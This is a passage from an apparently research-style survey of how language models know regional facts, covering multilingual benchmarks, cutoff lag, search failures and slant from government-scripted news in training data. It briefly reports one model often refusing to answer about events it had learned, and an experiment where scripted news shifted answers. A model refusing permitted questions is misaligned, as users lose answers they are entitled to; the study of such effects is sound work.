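Afolabi and colleagues also kept the questions in the Nigerian languages but asked for the answers in English. Average accuracy changed by less than 2 points in every language, so difficulty in writing Yorùbá or Hausa was not the main problem. However, the models still had to understand the questions in those languages, and the same models answered nearly twice as many Nigerian questions correctly in English. Afolabi and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that a model that fails in Yorùbá does not know the fact.

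The scores depend heavily on which facts are tested. Of the Nigerian items, 81 come from a single survey report, so the low scores may partly reflect whether models had learned that one document. In a second test, Afolabi and colleagues asked their best model English questions about all 54 African countries. It scored 26% on statistics but 96% on culture and 98% on politics. The culture and politics sets are small, and naming a well-known politician is probably easier than recalling what happened in a particular week of 2021. Still, a leading model can evidently answer questions about widely reported facts of African politics correctly while missing most of the statistics.

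### Exams and textbooks from the regions

In *INCLUDE-2.0*, Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) collected more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages from exams and licensing tests in 86 countries. They added English translations and sorted the questions by the kind of knowledge required. Some questions, such as those in mathematics, have the same answer everywhere. Some concern regional facts that English reference works document well, such as major wars, while others concern regional facts recorded mainly in local sources, such as folk customs and minor historical figures. Others depend on local rules, such as the voting age.

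Gemini 3.5 Flash correctly answered 86.4% of the original questions about widely documented regional facts and 75.2% of those about facts found mainly in local sources. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 showed larger drops. These drops are consistent with models learning most easily what many sources repeat. However, the categories are approximate because the researchers used GPT-5.5 to judge which facts were widely documented, rather than counting documents.

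Romanou and colleagues also identified regional questions on which 23 models, taken together, did no better than guessing in either language. These made up 13.6% of all regional questions, but 34% of those from Ghana, 30% from Nigeria, 25% from Ethiopia, 19.5% from Egypt, 17% from Iran and 15% from Kenya. The researchers warn against comparing countries, because the exams differ in subject and difficulty.

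The African figures call for caution for two further reasons. Most of the models tested were open models much weaker than GPT-5.5, which may know some of the missing answers. The Nigerian questions also come in 13 languages, including small ones such as Tyap and Jju, and GPT-5.5 produced all the English translations without anyone checking every one. If it misunderstood a question in Tyap, the other models would have failed on the English version too, and a weakness in the language would look like a missing fact.

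Accuracy also varies widely between languages within a region. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 90.5% on the exams in Nepali and 83.5% on those in Telugu, but only 37% on those in Maithili, which is spoken in India and Nepal. In Oromo, one of Ethiopia's largest languages, it scored 23%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. The exams include science and mathematics, so the scores measure language skills as well as regional knowledge.

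In Arabic, by contrast, the average model did about as well as in English on exam questions from Egypt, Jordan, Qatar and the Palestinian territories, with differences of less than 1 point. It did worse in Arabic on questions from Morocco (by 2.6 points) and the United Arab Emirates (by 3.5 points). Trouble reading Arabic is therefore unlikely to be the main reason models miss facts about Egypt or Jordan.

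*L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (Jain, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,471 questions about India, drawn from textbooks and reference books and translated into 19 Indian languages. In English, Google's open model Gemma 4 31B correctly answered 73% of the questions on political science, 65% on history, 51% on law and 38% on sports. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 87% overall, but it had also written and screened the questions. The scores show that what a model knows about a country depends heavily on the subject, but they can't measure a gap between regions without matching questions on another country.

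### How a fact crosses from one language to another

If a newspaper reports an event only in Hindi, a model may still be able to answer an English question about it. *ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham et al., 2025) describes two possible mechanisms. The model could store the fact in a form that does not depend on any language, or it could in effect translate the fact while answering. Researchers have looked for language-independent storage by editing a fact in a model in one language and checking whether its answer changes in another. They have also recorded which of a model's internal units activate for the same fact in different languages. *ECLeKTic* describes both methods as imprecise, and neither works on commercial models whose parameters are secret.

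They tested the models' answers instead. An ordinary consistency test translates a question and checks whether the answer stays the same, but a model can pass by learning the fact separately in each language. To avoid this, Goldman and colleagues chose Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages, wrote 384 questions about them and translated each into the other 11. They then calculated

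transfer score = facts answered correctly in both languages / facts answered correctly in the original language

GPT-4o scored highest, at 67%, followed by Gemini 2.0 Pro at 65%. The smaller open models scored between 17% and 40%. Even the leading models of early 2025 therefore failed to recall about a third of their knowledge when asked in another language.

Facts transferred out of Hindi more easily than into it. Gemini 2.0 Pro averaged 78.6% on facts from Hindi articles when asked in other languages, and 59.6% on foreign facts when asked in Hindi. Transfer also worked better between languages with the same script, probably in part because names keep the same spelling. Indonesian, which uses the Latin alphabet, did as well as the European languages even though it is unrelated to them.

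The Hindi figure may overstate how much knowledge transfers from Hindi. Goldman and colleagues assume that a topic without an English Wikipedia article hardly appears in English text. But India has a large English-language press, so a local politician or film may appear often in English-language newspapers without having an English Wikipedia article. Some of the apparent transfer could then be facts the model learned in English.

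Clues in the question help the model recall facts. Gemini 2.0 Flash's transfer score rose from 62% to 70% when the question named the language that held the answer, and to 76% when it also gave the article's title. The model scored 96% when given the article's opening text, even though that text was still in the original language. It could therefore read across languages easily but had difficulty recalling facts from memory. *Where's Waldo?* (Ki, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that newer commercial models given documents in two languages could generally use a fact that appeared in only one of them, whichever language the question was in.

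Romanou and colleagues' more recent test gave the four leading commercial models regional exam questions in the original language and in English. The models got the English version wrong for about a fifth of the questions they had answered correctly in the original language. How much they gained from the original language depended on the kind of fact. The table shows how many points more accurate each model was in the original language than in English.

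| Model | Same answer everywhere | Regional, widely documented | Regional, mainly in local sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5.6 | 4.7 | 11.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 9.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −1.1 | −1.0 | 6.8 |

For widely documented facts, the advantage of asking in the original language was about the same as for questions with no regional content, where it cannot come from local knowledge. For facts found mainly in local sources, the advantage was 5 to 8 points larger. This suggests that models can reach some knowledge more easily in the language they learned it from. The advantage may also have been larger because local terms are hard to translate, which could have made the English versions of these questions less clear.

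Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, studied the same effect in about 80 models and 13 languages, including Hindi, Bengali, Telugu, Nepali, Arabic and Persian. They used general questions and questions about local culture, and asked both in English and in the local language. To compare sets of different difficulty, they modeled the chance of a correct answer as

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

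where θ is the model's ability with one type of question in one language and b is the difficulty of the question. They then subtracted the language gap on general questions from the language gap on local ones. Whatever is left should be an advantage in reaching local knowledge, separate from how well the model handles the language.

For Telugu and Nepali, the average gap in ability relative to English was −1.22 on general questions and −0.27 on questions about local culture. On these figures, a model that answers half of the questions correctly in English would answer about 23% of the general questions correctly in Telugu or Nepali, but 43% of the local ones. Zhang and colleagues found a smaller gap on local questions in 98% of their combinations of model and language.

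A weakness of this design is that the general questions were originally in English and the local ones in the local language. If translation makes questions a little harder, models would score lower on the general questions in Telugu and on the local ones in English, which would produce the same pattern without any difference in knowledge. Native speakers checked the translations of the local questions, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

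Jain and colleagues provide evidence without this weakness. Their questions were originally in English, so translation should have made the Hindi versions harder, yet Gemma 4 31B scored 66.9% in Hindi and 62.2% in English. This model, at least, seems to recall facts about India in Hindi that it misses in English. The effect did not appear in most of the other Indian languages they report, such as Tamil, in which the model scored 56.9%.

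A model that has learned a fact printed only in Hindi has a good chance of recalling it in English. It is far more likely to have learned a story that many Hindi outlets repeated than one in a single local paper. A clue in the English question, such as the full name of a person or place, also helps recall.

The evidence for Hausa is much weaker, because ECLeKTic includes no African language. Most Hausa text uses the Latin alphabet, unlike Amharic, which has its own script, and this should help models recall in English what they learned in Hausa. But the open collections contain few Hausa pages, so a model probably never learns a fact that appeared only in one Hausa radio report, and cannot recall it in any language. On Nigerian statistics, GPT-5.6 scored 29% in Hausa and 28% in English. This suggests that it could draw on roughly the same limited knowledge in both languages, but does not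 show where that knowledge came from.

### Models trained for a region

A developer might try to close the region gap by training a model on more text from the region, but the results so far are mixed. Sarvam 30B, which the Indian company Sarvam trained on a large amount of Indian-language text, scored 48.7% on Jain and colleagues' questions in English. Gemma 4 31B, a general model of about the same size, scored 62.2%. The gap was larger in Hindi, where Sarvam scored about 39% and Gemma about 67%, and Gemma scored higher in every Indian language they tested. The comparison shows that a strong general model can answer more questions about India correctly than one made for India. It does not show that the Indian text was useless, because the models differ in many other ways, including the total amount and quality of their training data.

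Afolabi and colleagues also tested two small models adapted to African languages, N-ATLaS and AfroLlama. They scored 15% and 11% on questions in English about Nigerian statistics, at most about half the scores of the best commercial models. N-ATLaS was trained on roughly 200,000 examples in Igbo but answered only 6% of the questions correctly in that language. Such examples mainly teach a model to follow instructions and write fluently, so they may add few facts. The test did not include the original versions of the two models, so its results can't show whether the adaptation helped.

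Zhang and colleagues found a clearer but narrower benefit. On questions about local culture, two models from the United Arab Emirates did much better in Arabic than in English, while other models did slightly worse in Arabic. Chinese and French models showed a similar advantage in their own languages. The study compared each model with itself across languages, so the results do not show that the Emirati models knew more about the Arab world than GPT-5.4 did. One Persian and one Arabic model, both adapted from general models, had a slightly smaller advantage in reaching local knowledge than ordinary models did. The extra training seems to have improved their command of the language more than their knowledge.

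The only evidence here on news events comes from TiEBe, which tested Qwen models trained with an emphasis on Chinese data, two models from a Brazilian company and one from the French company Mistral. All of them had large accuracy gaps between regions. GPT-4.1 was at least 15 points more accurate on average than any model outside OpenAI. Sabiá-3, one of the Brazilian models, often refused to answer even about events from before its training cutoff, so its score understates how much it had learned.

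The cleanest experiment on regional text concerns language tasks. In *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs*, Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini (2025) took a small model trained on a trillion tokens of English and trained it further on about 120 billion tokens of Portuguese. Its score on 14 Portuguese tasks rose from 17.4 to 27.1, on a scale where random guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100. Another trillion tokens of English raised the same starting model's score to only 20.9. A model trained on the Portuguese text alone scored 11.7, so the English training also helped. The tasks included school exams, movie reviews and questions about short passages, so the model could have improved because it understood Portuguese better, without remembering more Brazilian events.

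## How late models learn of regional events

When a government falls in Dhaka, a model can't name the new one from parametric knowledge until the English-language press has reported the change and a developer has collected the reports, trained a model on them and released it. Training also has to make the new name a more likely answer than the old one, which may appear in years of earlier text.

The change of government in Bangladesh in August 2024 shows how unequal these delays can be. Sheikh Hasina, prime minister since January 2009, resigned on 5 August after weeks of protests and fled to India. Three days later Muhammad Yunus, an economist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, became head of an interim government. English-language outlets in Dhaka, Delhi and London reported both events within hours. Models that could have learned of them from training appeared much later. The table gives dates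 from *LLMLagBench* for four models released in 2025. The third column shows the last point at which a model's answers to questions about the news became sharply worse.

| Model | Declared cutoff | Last detected drop | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | July 2024 | September 2023 | 5 August 2025 |
| Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | August 2024 | March 2024 | 5 April 2025 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | November 2024 | December 2024 | 19 February 2025 |
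| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | January 2025 | December 2024 | 22 May 2025 |

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b exactly a year after Hasina resigned, but its training data ended before the resignation. Llama 4 Scout is a borderline case, because its training data ran into the month of the resignation but its knowledge of the news had already declined by that March. The training data for Grok 3 and Claude Sonnet 4, released six and nine months after the resignation, probably included articles about it.

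Even those two could still have named Hasina when asked for the prime minister of Bangladesh. Fifteen years of articles called her prime minister, and articles from Yunus's first months in office named no new one because his title was chief adviser.

### How far local reports run ahead of English ones

The best measurements of press delay come from disease surveillance. Health agencies want to hear of outbreaks early, so researchers have built systems that scan the news in many languages and record when each report appeared.

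Collier (2011), in *Towards cross-lingual alerting for bursty epidemic events*, used one such system, BioCaster, to follow 16 outbreaks from January to May 2010. BioCaster translated news from 12 languages into English, counted the reports about each disease in each country, and raised an alarm when the count jumped. Collier compared its alarms, first from English news alone and then from all 13 languages, with alerts from ProMED-mail, a network of expert volunteers. With one of the five alarm methods, adding the other languages raised the share of ProMED alerts that BioCaster matched or anticipated from 52% to 67%. The average lead over ProMED appears to have increased by 0.6 to 1.3 days, depending on the method. The added languages also produced more false alarms.

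A gain of about a day may understate the real difference, because Collier counted an alarm as correct only if it came within the seven days before a ProMED alert. An alarm based on a local report two weeks before the alert would have counted as a mistake. The 13 languages included Arabic, French and Portuguese, but none from South Asia or Sub-Saharan Africa.

One of the outbreaks was picked up late even though it had been reported in English. On 4 March 2010 the Angola Press Agency reported eight cholera deaths in Namibe province. It published in English, Portuguese, French and Spanish, and the website allAfrica republished the report the same day. BioCaster missed the English version and found the Spanish one on 6 March. ProMED did not cite the report until 19 March, 15 days after it appeared in English.

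News of the Ebola epidemic in West Africa was delayed longer, mostly before any journalist was involved. According to *Automated monitoring of tweets for early detection of the 2014 Ebola epidemic*, the suspected first patient, a two-year-old boy in Guinea, died on 6 December 2013. A local health post raised an internal alert on 24 January. The first public notice that the monitoring service HealthMap found was on a French news website on 14 March. ProMED followed in English on 22 March and the World Health Organization on 23 March. These two English sources were eight or nine days behind the French website, which was already more than three months behind the first death.

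Journalists publish quickly once they hear of an outbreak. *Low-Cost National Media-Based Surveillance System for Public Health Events, Bangladesh* describes a system that collected news in Bengali and English, and found that reports appeared within 24 hours of the media learning of an outbreak. *Comparing timeliness, content, and disease severity* found that official sources trailed informal ones, such as the news, by a median of only 1.26 days.

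Missed events are a bigger problem than late ones. *What's unusual in online disease outbreak news?* describes an earlier, English-only version of BioCaster that never reported a 2008 dengue epidemic in the Brazilian state of Ceará and did not detect the 2009 influenza pandemic in Mexico until 21 April. *Evaluation of Local Media Surveillance for Improved Disease Recognition and Monitoring* describes a pilot in which people who read local media found health events that would otherwise not have reached HealthMap. English reports of these events may still have existed, since BioCaster overlooked an English report in Angola and could have done so elsewhere.

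In *Early Detection and Surveillance of Infectious Disease Outbreaks in Nigeria*, Kolawole, Quigley and colleagues (2026) added 115 Nigerian Pidgin search terms to EPIWATCH, another monitoring system. EPIWATCH then found 112 outbreak reports in March 2024, against a median of 27 for March in earlier years. The Pidgin terms probably don't explain the whole fourfold increase, because reports were already rising. EPIWATCH had found 63 reports of Lassa fever in March 2022 without any Pidgin terms, and later found 73 with them. The study counted reports but didn't measure how early they appeared, so it can't show whether Pidgin outlets publish before English ones.

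Wikipedia could be used to measure the same delay for politics and disasters. *How much is Wikipedia Lagging Behind News?* (2017) defined lag as the time between the first news report of a person or event and its first appearance in Wikipedia, and calculated it using New York Times articles from 2001 to 2007. A similar calculation for the Bengali and English editions would show how long after a Bangladeshi event appears in one edition it appears in the other. Nobody appears to have published that comparison.

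### Measuring an effective cutoff

The next delay, between publication and a trained model, is easier to measure, and Cheng and colleagues worked out a way to do it without seeing the training data. They took 5,000 of the most edited Wikipedia pages and saved a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They then gave the opening of every version to a model and calculated its perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts a text:

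perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model assigned to the i-th token, given the ones before it. Text that closely resembles the training data gets a low perplexity. For each month, the researchers discarded the highest and lowest 2.5% of scores and averaged the rest. The month with the lowest average is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

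The method found the correct month for three models trained on the Pile, an open collection with a Wikipedia copy from March 2020. Their perplexity was lowest on Wikipedia pages as they stood that month. RedPajama's training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but the model matched the pages as they stood in mid-2019.

The gap of almost four years arises because other websites republish Wikipedia pages, and Common Crawl keeps collecting those copies long after the originals have changed. More than 80% of the Wikipedia text in RedPajama's training data came from versions older than 2023. RefinedWeb, another collection, contains no pages from wikipedia.org, but a model trained on it still matched Wikipedia pages from around January 2020.

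Deduplication, the removal of repeated text, ought to help, but it can fail in two ways. Exact-match software keeps both versions of a page if they differ only in spacing or footnote numbers, so many old versions survive. Deduplication can also remove copies that developers included on purpose. The Pile, for example, contained its 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times to give it more weight. Cheng and colleagues found that a model trained on a deduplicated Pile had an earlier effective cutoff than one trained on the original.

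A low perplexity for the 2019 version of a page means that the 2019 wording is the most familiar to the model, but the model may still answer a question about 2022 correctly. The method also needs the model's probabilities, which companies seldom release in full. *LLMLagBench* avoids both problems by asking the model questions. Its researchers took about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, had a language model draft questions from them, and kept 1,713 that nobody could have answered before the event. They scored each answer from 0 to 2, arranged the scores by date, and used a statistical method to find where the average changed abruptly.

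Claude Sonnet 4 scored an average of 1.25 on events before February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 on later events. Hasina's resignation falls in the middle period, and the model refused to answer nearly half of the questions about that period. *LLMLagBench* suggests that such a drop marks the start of a new training phase with less data. But at least 13 of the models it tested, from nine developers, show a drop in February 2023, and nine developers are unlikely to have all changed phase at the same time. A shared source of text seems a better explanation. The last crawls in RedPajama and RefinedWeb date from January and February 2023, and the CC-News archive began to shrink that year. A change in the questions could also have produced the drop.

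This test's weakness for regional events is that all its questions come from 11 US and British outlets, and half come from just two, the Independent and the Daily Mail. The detected dates therefore apply to the kind of news those outlets print. The researchers planned versions for individual countries, starting with Poland, but none seems to have appeared.

Nobody appears to have used either method to compare regions or languages, and the result is hard to predict. Old copies could even be a bigger problem in English than in other languages, since Li and colleagues found far more repeated articles in English.

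### When the old answer wins

A model can give an outdated answer even when its training data includes an article with the current one. *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2021) found that a model trained on undated text from many years often gave the most common or newsworthy answer from the whole period, regardless of the year in the question. The test sentences included ones about the head of the United Kingdom's government and the coach of Real Madrid.

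More recent work separates this mistake from the unavoidable one. In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) collected the dated histories of 1,342 facts, such as who heads a government, coaches a team or owns a company. They say a fact has drifted if the correct answer now differs from the one at the model's cutoff. Llama 2, whose cutoff they take to be September 2022, named Tom Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania in 2024. Wolf was in office at the cutoff, so this error was unavoidable. The model also named Thomas Tuchel as coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026. Tuchel had left before the cutoff, so the model had either failed to learn of his departure or given it too little weight.

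The same distinction applies to Bangladesh, where Sheikh Hasina was ousted as prime minister in August 2024. The training data for gpt-oss-120b ends in June 2024, so in 2025 it could only have been out of date about her because the change came after its cutoff, as with Llama 2 and Wolf. Claude Sonnet 4's training data runs to March 2025, so if it had named her as head of government, it would have been wrong about a change that came before its cutoff, as in the Tuchel case.

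Thin coverage does not by itself make this mistake more likely. If a country gets a tenth of Britain's coverage both before and after a change of leader, the ratio of old name to new is the same as in Britain. Thin coverage favors the old name if a model must see a fact some minimum number of times to learn it, or if foreign reporters arrive for a coup and leave before the new government starts to act. Both seem plausible, but no published study has tested either by country.

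Some evidence suggests that outdated answers about heads of state are not a widespread problem. Claude Opus 5 did very well on Afolabi and colleagues' African politics questions, which covered subjects such as national leaders. But they did not report how many of those leaders had taken office recently, and a question about a president who has held office for 20 years can't show whether a model's knowledge is out of date.

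Elbadry and colleagues also found that models carry some information about which of their facts are out of date. They trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of six open models to predict whether a fact had changed since the cutoff. Given one changed fact and one unchanged fact, it scored the changed one higher 80% to 93% of the time, depending on the model. Methods based on the model's confidence did no better than chance. If a system could look up only a fifth of its answers, choosing them with the classifier would catch 63% of the stale facts, compared with 45% using a measure of the model's uncertainty. The paper does not break down the results by country, so it is unclear whether the signal is as strong for facts about Nigerian governors as for facts about American ones.

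### Does a press delay of days matter?

A press delay of a few days looks trivial compared with the months that training takes. The four models in the table came out between three and thirteen months after their declared cutoffs. Suppose a developer stops collecting text on date T and the English-language press reports an event d days late. The delay causes the model to miss the event only if it happened in the last d days before T. If the delay is eight days, as it was for Ebola in Guinea, and a new model comes out each year, about 2% of the year's events fall in that window, and the next model can learn about them.

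The objection is right about first reports, but it assumes that one report is enough for a model to learn of an event. Much of the text about an event may appear months later. If an election in Malawi gets three English articles in its first week and most of its analysis a year later, a model's effective cutoff for Malawian elections could fall well before its cutoff for British ones, even if the first reports of both appeared on the same day. In tests by Almeida and colleagues, accuracy fell sharply for events after the training cutoff, but they did not check whether it starts to fall sooner for some countries than for others.

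Events that the English-language press never reports are a more serious loss, because they don't appear in English text later either. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) compared models' claims about topics from eight countries with the English and local-language Wikipedia pages. For five of the countries, the claims matched the two sets of pages to significantly different degrees. The study takes this as a sign that models leave out knowledge nobody has presented in English. A model can recover some of that knowledge from local-language text if there is enough of it.

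Models' failure on old facts is the clearest sign that those facts are missing from the training data. In Romanou and colleagues' study, the regional exam questions that models missed in both languages mostly concern settled matters that have had years to reach the training data. Afolabi and colleagues tested this directly with Nigerian statistics. Models scored 9.2% on questions from the 2006 census and 8.6% on those from a 2024 survey, so 18 extra years had made almost no difference. The researchers suspect that the figures are in PDF tables that training data rarely includes. However, only three of the questions draw on the 2006 census, which weakens the comparison.

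Reports that nobody updates cause a different problem. The English-language press may report 40 dead on the day of a flood but never report the final count of 200, or cover an arrest but not the acquittal. The model then learns only the early version, and so do later models.

### When a model can search

Live search removes the months of delay caused by training, so the press delay makes up more of the remaining lag. In Guinea, someone asking in English on 18 March 2014 about a strange fever might have found nothing, although a French website had reported it four days earlier. A system that searched in French could have answered. The gap is short, and only a small share of the errors in live news tests concern timing, but people most need answers in the first days of an epidemic or a coup.

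Search also leaves some of the older lag in place, because a model has to identify when a search is needed. In *BlindToChange*, Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi (2026) tested eight leading models on deaths and departures from office between February and June 2026, after all the models' training cutoffs. They asked about each change directly, and also made a request in which the change mattered but was not mentioned. For example, Anne Hidalgo left office as mayor of Paris on 28 March. The direct question was whether she is currently mayor, and the indirect request was for leaders of European capitals who could sign a pledge on behalf of their cities.

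The models almost always found the change when they were asked directly and had plenty of time to reason. On the indirect requests, using their developers' search tools, their accuracy was typically 15 points lower for people who had left office and 27.5 points lower for people who had died. When the researchers gave every model the same search tool and logged the queries, they found that in most of the failures involving deaths, the model had run no relevant search. Some models searched instead for a person's recent activities and found articles from before the change, which made the old fact look current.

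Phukan and colleagues do not compare regions, and their method would make that difficult. They kept a question only if the model, with search switched off, recommended the person in all three attempts. Famous people pass that filter more easily than a Nigerian state governor. Models may do better with less familiar officials, because they may be more likely to search when they have no name in memory. But they may do worse if the pages they find are few and undated.

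### How to measure lag by region

No published study appears to have measured lag by region directly, though the materials to do so exist. A researcher could list changes of governor, minister and mayor in Nigeria, Bangladesh, Kenya and the United Kingdom, spread over the three years before a model's declared cutoff, and match them by the importance of the office. Local newspapers should supply the dates, because a list drawn from English sources would omit the changes that matter most here. For each change, the researcher would record the first local-language report, the first English report and the number of English articles that followed.

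The model would then answer in English, without search, who holds each office. The researcher would count the current holder, a former holder, another name and a refusal separately, and fit a curve for each country:

P(current holder) = C / (1 + e^(−(a − L)/s))

In this formula, a is the age of the change, measured in months before the declared cutoff, and s sets how gradually accuracy rises with age. C is the model's accuracy on changes old enough to have had ample time to enter the training data, and L is the age at which accuracy reaches half of C. If Nigeria had a low C and the same L as Britain, the model would be missing Nigerian facts permanently. If it had the same C as Britain and an L six months higher, the model would be learning them late. Repeating the questions in Hausa or Bengali would show whether the model learns the new name sooner in the local language.

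The perplexity method offers a second measurement for models with open parameters. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, 100 documents per month gave about the same effective cutoff as 5,000. Many countries have 100 Wikipedia pages that editors update regularly, so a researcher could estimate separate effective cutoffs for Kenya and Bangladesh, and for the Swahili and Bengali editions of Wikipedia.

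## How slant in news text passes into a model's answers

Waight and colleagues ran the most complete test of whether a model picks up the slant of the news it learns from, in six connected studies of government-controlled news. Most of their work concerns China, where the Communist Party's Publicity Department sends newspapers scripts to print. Researchers know the origin and slant of these scripts, so they can look for the scripts in training data and then test their effect on a model's answers.

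### Government scripts in the training data

Waight and colleagues compared two collections of articles with the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training collection derived from Common Crawl. The first held 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier work had identified as following a central government script. The second held 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches users about Xi Jinping's political thought. The researchers counted a web page as a match if enough of its five-word sequences also appeared in one of the articles. Two assistants checked a sample of matched pairs of pages and articles just above the threshold. One judged that 86% of them involved copying, and the other 95%.

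About 3.1 million pages matched, which is 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX. Pages about soccer or the weather matched at roughly that rate, but 3% to 24% of pages that mentioned political leaders or institutions matched, depending on the term. A model trained on this collection would therefore learn about Chinese politics from pages that are much more heavily scripted than the collection as a whole.

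Only 12% of the matching pages came from a known government or news website, so a developer who excluded state outlets by web address would still keep most of the scripted text. Li and colleagues counted state media pages by web address, so their count would also miss these copies.

Waight and colleagues also report that the matching pages outnumber pages from Chinese Wikipedia by 41 to 1. That ratio overstates the difference because it compares text copied anywhere on the web with the pages of a single site. When they searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, the ratio fell to 12 to 1.

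The training data of commercial models is secret, so the researchers instead tested what those models had memorized. They took 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of the state texts, gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and let it continue. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed phrases common on the Chinese web.

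Memory is a better explanation than guessing for how the models completed the state phrases, even though official language is formulaic. Waight and colleagues looked up how each opening continued in a sample of about 9.5 million Chinese web pages. Only 6% of the state openings had a single ending, compared with 44% of the ordinary ones, so the state endings should have been harder to guess.

Newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, complete even more of the phrases, according to *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the project's website. The researchers told only the newer models to continue the text without commentary, so the old and new rates are not exactly comparable.

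### Adding news to a model

To test whether scripted news changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues used Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese text. They gave separate copies of it further pretraining on three sets of Chinese documents:

- news articles that followed a government script
- other articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length
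- ordinary web pages from CulturaX, without those that resembled the state texts

Each copy then received the same post-training, mostly in English. The researchers asked each copy, in Chinese, 144 questions about China. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favorable to China than the answer from a Llama 2 model with the same post-training but no added Chinese text. If 50% of a copy's answers were judged more favorable, that would mean no difference.

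After only 6,400 examples of scripted news, the model gave the more favorable answer almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news and ordinary web text moved the answers in the same direction but had smaller effects, with web text having the smallest.

When asked "Is China an autocracy?", for example, the original model said yes. The copy trained on 64,000 examples of scripted news said China was a democratic country. The copy trained on other state-controlled news also rejected the word "autocratic" but described the system as a hybrid. The copy trained on web pages still called China an autocratic state, although its answers to the whole set of questions had become more favorable.

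This experiment provides the causal evidence that comparisons between countries lack, because the copies of the model differed only in the text the researchers had added. It does not show how large the effect is in a commercial model. The 80% figure measures how often an answer was more favorable, not by how much, so many small changes could produce it. The model was also trained on the Chinese documents at the end of its pretraining, and models tend to retain recent text best. A reviewer for the journal objected that commercial developers mix state news with neutral and critical writing, whereas the text added to this model was nearly all state news. The same 6,400 articles would presumably have a much smaller effect if they were mixed into trillions of tokens.

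In follow-up tests, training on scripted Chinese news also made answers more favorable to China in Japanese and, to a lesser extent, in Korean. Waight and colleagues attribute this to shared characters, which let a model reuse some of what it learned. The effect was weaker in English. The researchers repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model, and reached the same conclusions.

### Asking commercial models in two languages

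If slanted text mostly affects answers in its own language, commercial models should describe China's government more favorably in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues tested this first on GPT-3.5. They translated its answers so that nine research assistants could not tell the original language, then asked them to choose the more favorable answer in each pair. The assistants chose the answer originally in Chinese 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% of the time for other questions.

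With a language model as the judge, the share was 69% for Claude 3 Sonnet and 88% for the larger Claude 3 Opus. It was 73% for GPT-3.5 and 84% for GPT-4o. In both families, the more capable model showed the bigger difference between languages.

The models were also more favorable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, in 54% to 78% of comparisons, but showed no clear pattern for the United States or the United Kingdom. This result comes closest to the case of a reader asking in English about Sudan or Pakistan, because it concerns how text in one language portrays other countries. Chinese coverage of friendly governments is a plausible source of this slant, but Waight and colleagues did not trace these answers to particular articles.

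To check that their own questions had not produced the effect, they also used real people's questions, taking 822 from WildChat (a collection of conversations with ChatGPT) and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer websites. All of these questions mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. Again, every model gave more favorable answers in Chinese.

In a sample of Chinese political requests from WildChat, about half asked ChatGPT to write something, such as a school essay or a work document, and about 30% asked for information or an opinion. Slant can therefore enter texts that people submit or publish under their own names, and readers have no reason to suspect that a model helped write them.

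### The audit of 37 countries

In the last of the six studies, Waight and colleagues looked for the same pattern outside China. They chose 37 countries that each contain at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language, which makes it more likely that a model's training text in that language comes from that country's press. They asked four models about 134 questions per country, in English and in the national language, on its leaders, institutions and political system.

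Six of the countries, counting Türkiye, are in South Asia, Africa or the Middle East. The table's last column gives each country's category in Reporters Without Borders' World Press Freedom Index. The five categories range from "good" to "very serious".

| Country | Language | Press freedom |
|---|---|---|
| India | Hindi | Very serious |
| Pakistan | Urdu | Very serious |
| Türkiye | Turkish | Very serious |
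| Nepal | Nepali | Problematic |
| Israel | Hebrew | Problematic |
| South Africa | Afrikaans | Satisfactory |

In the 37-country comparison, models tended to favor a national government more in the local language than in English if the country's press was less free. For countries with the freest presses, answers in the local language were about as favorable as those in English or slightly less so. The researchers generally did not find this pattern when they asked about the United States and China in the same 37 languages, so it is unlikely that some languages simply produce more favorable answers about every government.

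*Cross-National Audit*, another page on the project's website, reports the same pattern in newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It leaves out questions that a model refused to answer in either language. Refusals ranged from 2.5% for GPT-5.5 to 33.6% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the models' scores are based on somewhat different questions.

The audit covers the regions unevenly. It excludes Arabic, Swahili and Bengali because their speakers live in several countries. South Africa is the only Sub-Saharan African country it includes, and Afrikaans is the first language of only a minority there. The audit therefore provides almost no evidence about how African news affects models.

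State-controlled outlets supplied only about 0.02% of the Hindi pages in FineWeb-2, so if models are more favorable to the Indian government in Hindi than in English, articles from those outlets are unlikely to be the main reason. Private newspapers that support the government, or avoid offending it, could have the same effect. So could differences in opinion between people who write about Indian politics in Hindi and those who write about it in English. The press freedom index cannot separate these explanations because it combines political, legal and economic conditions with the safety of journalists.

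### What this means for news in English

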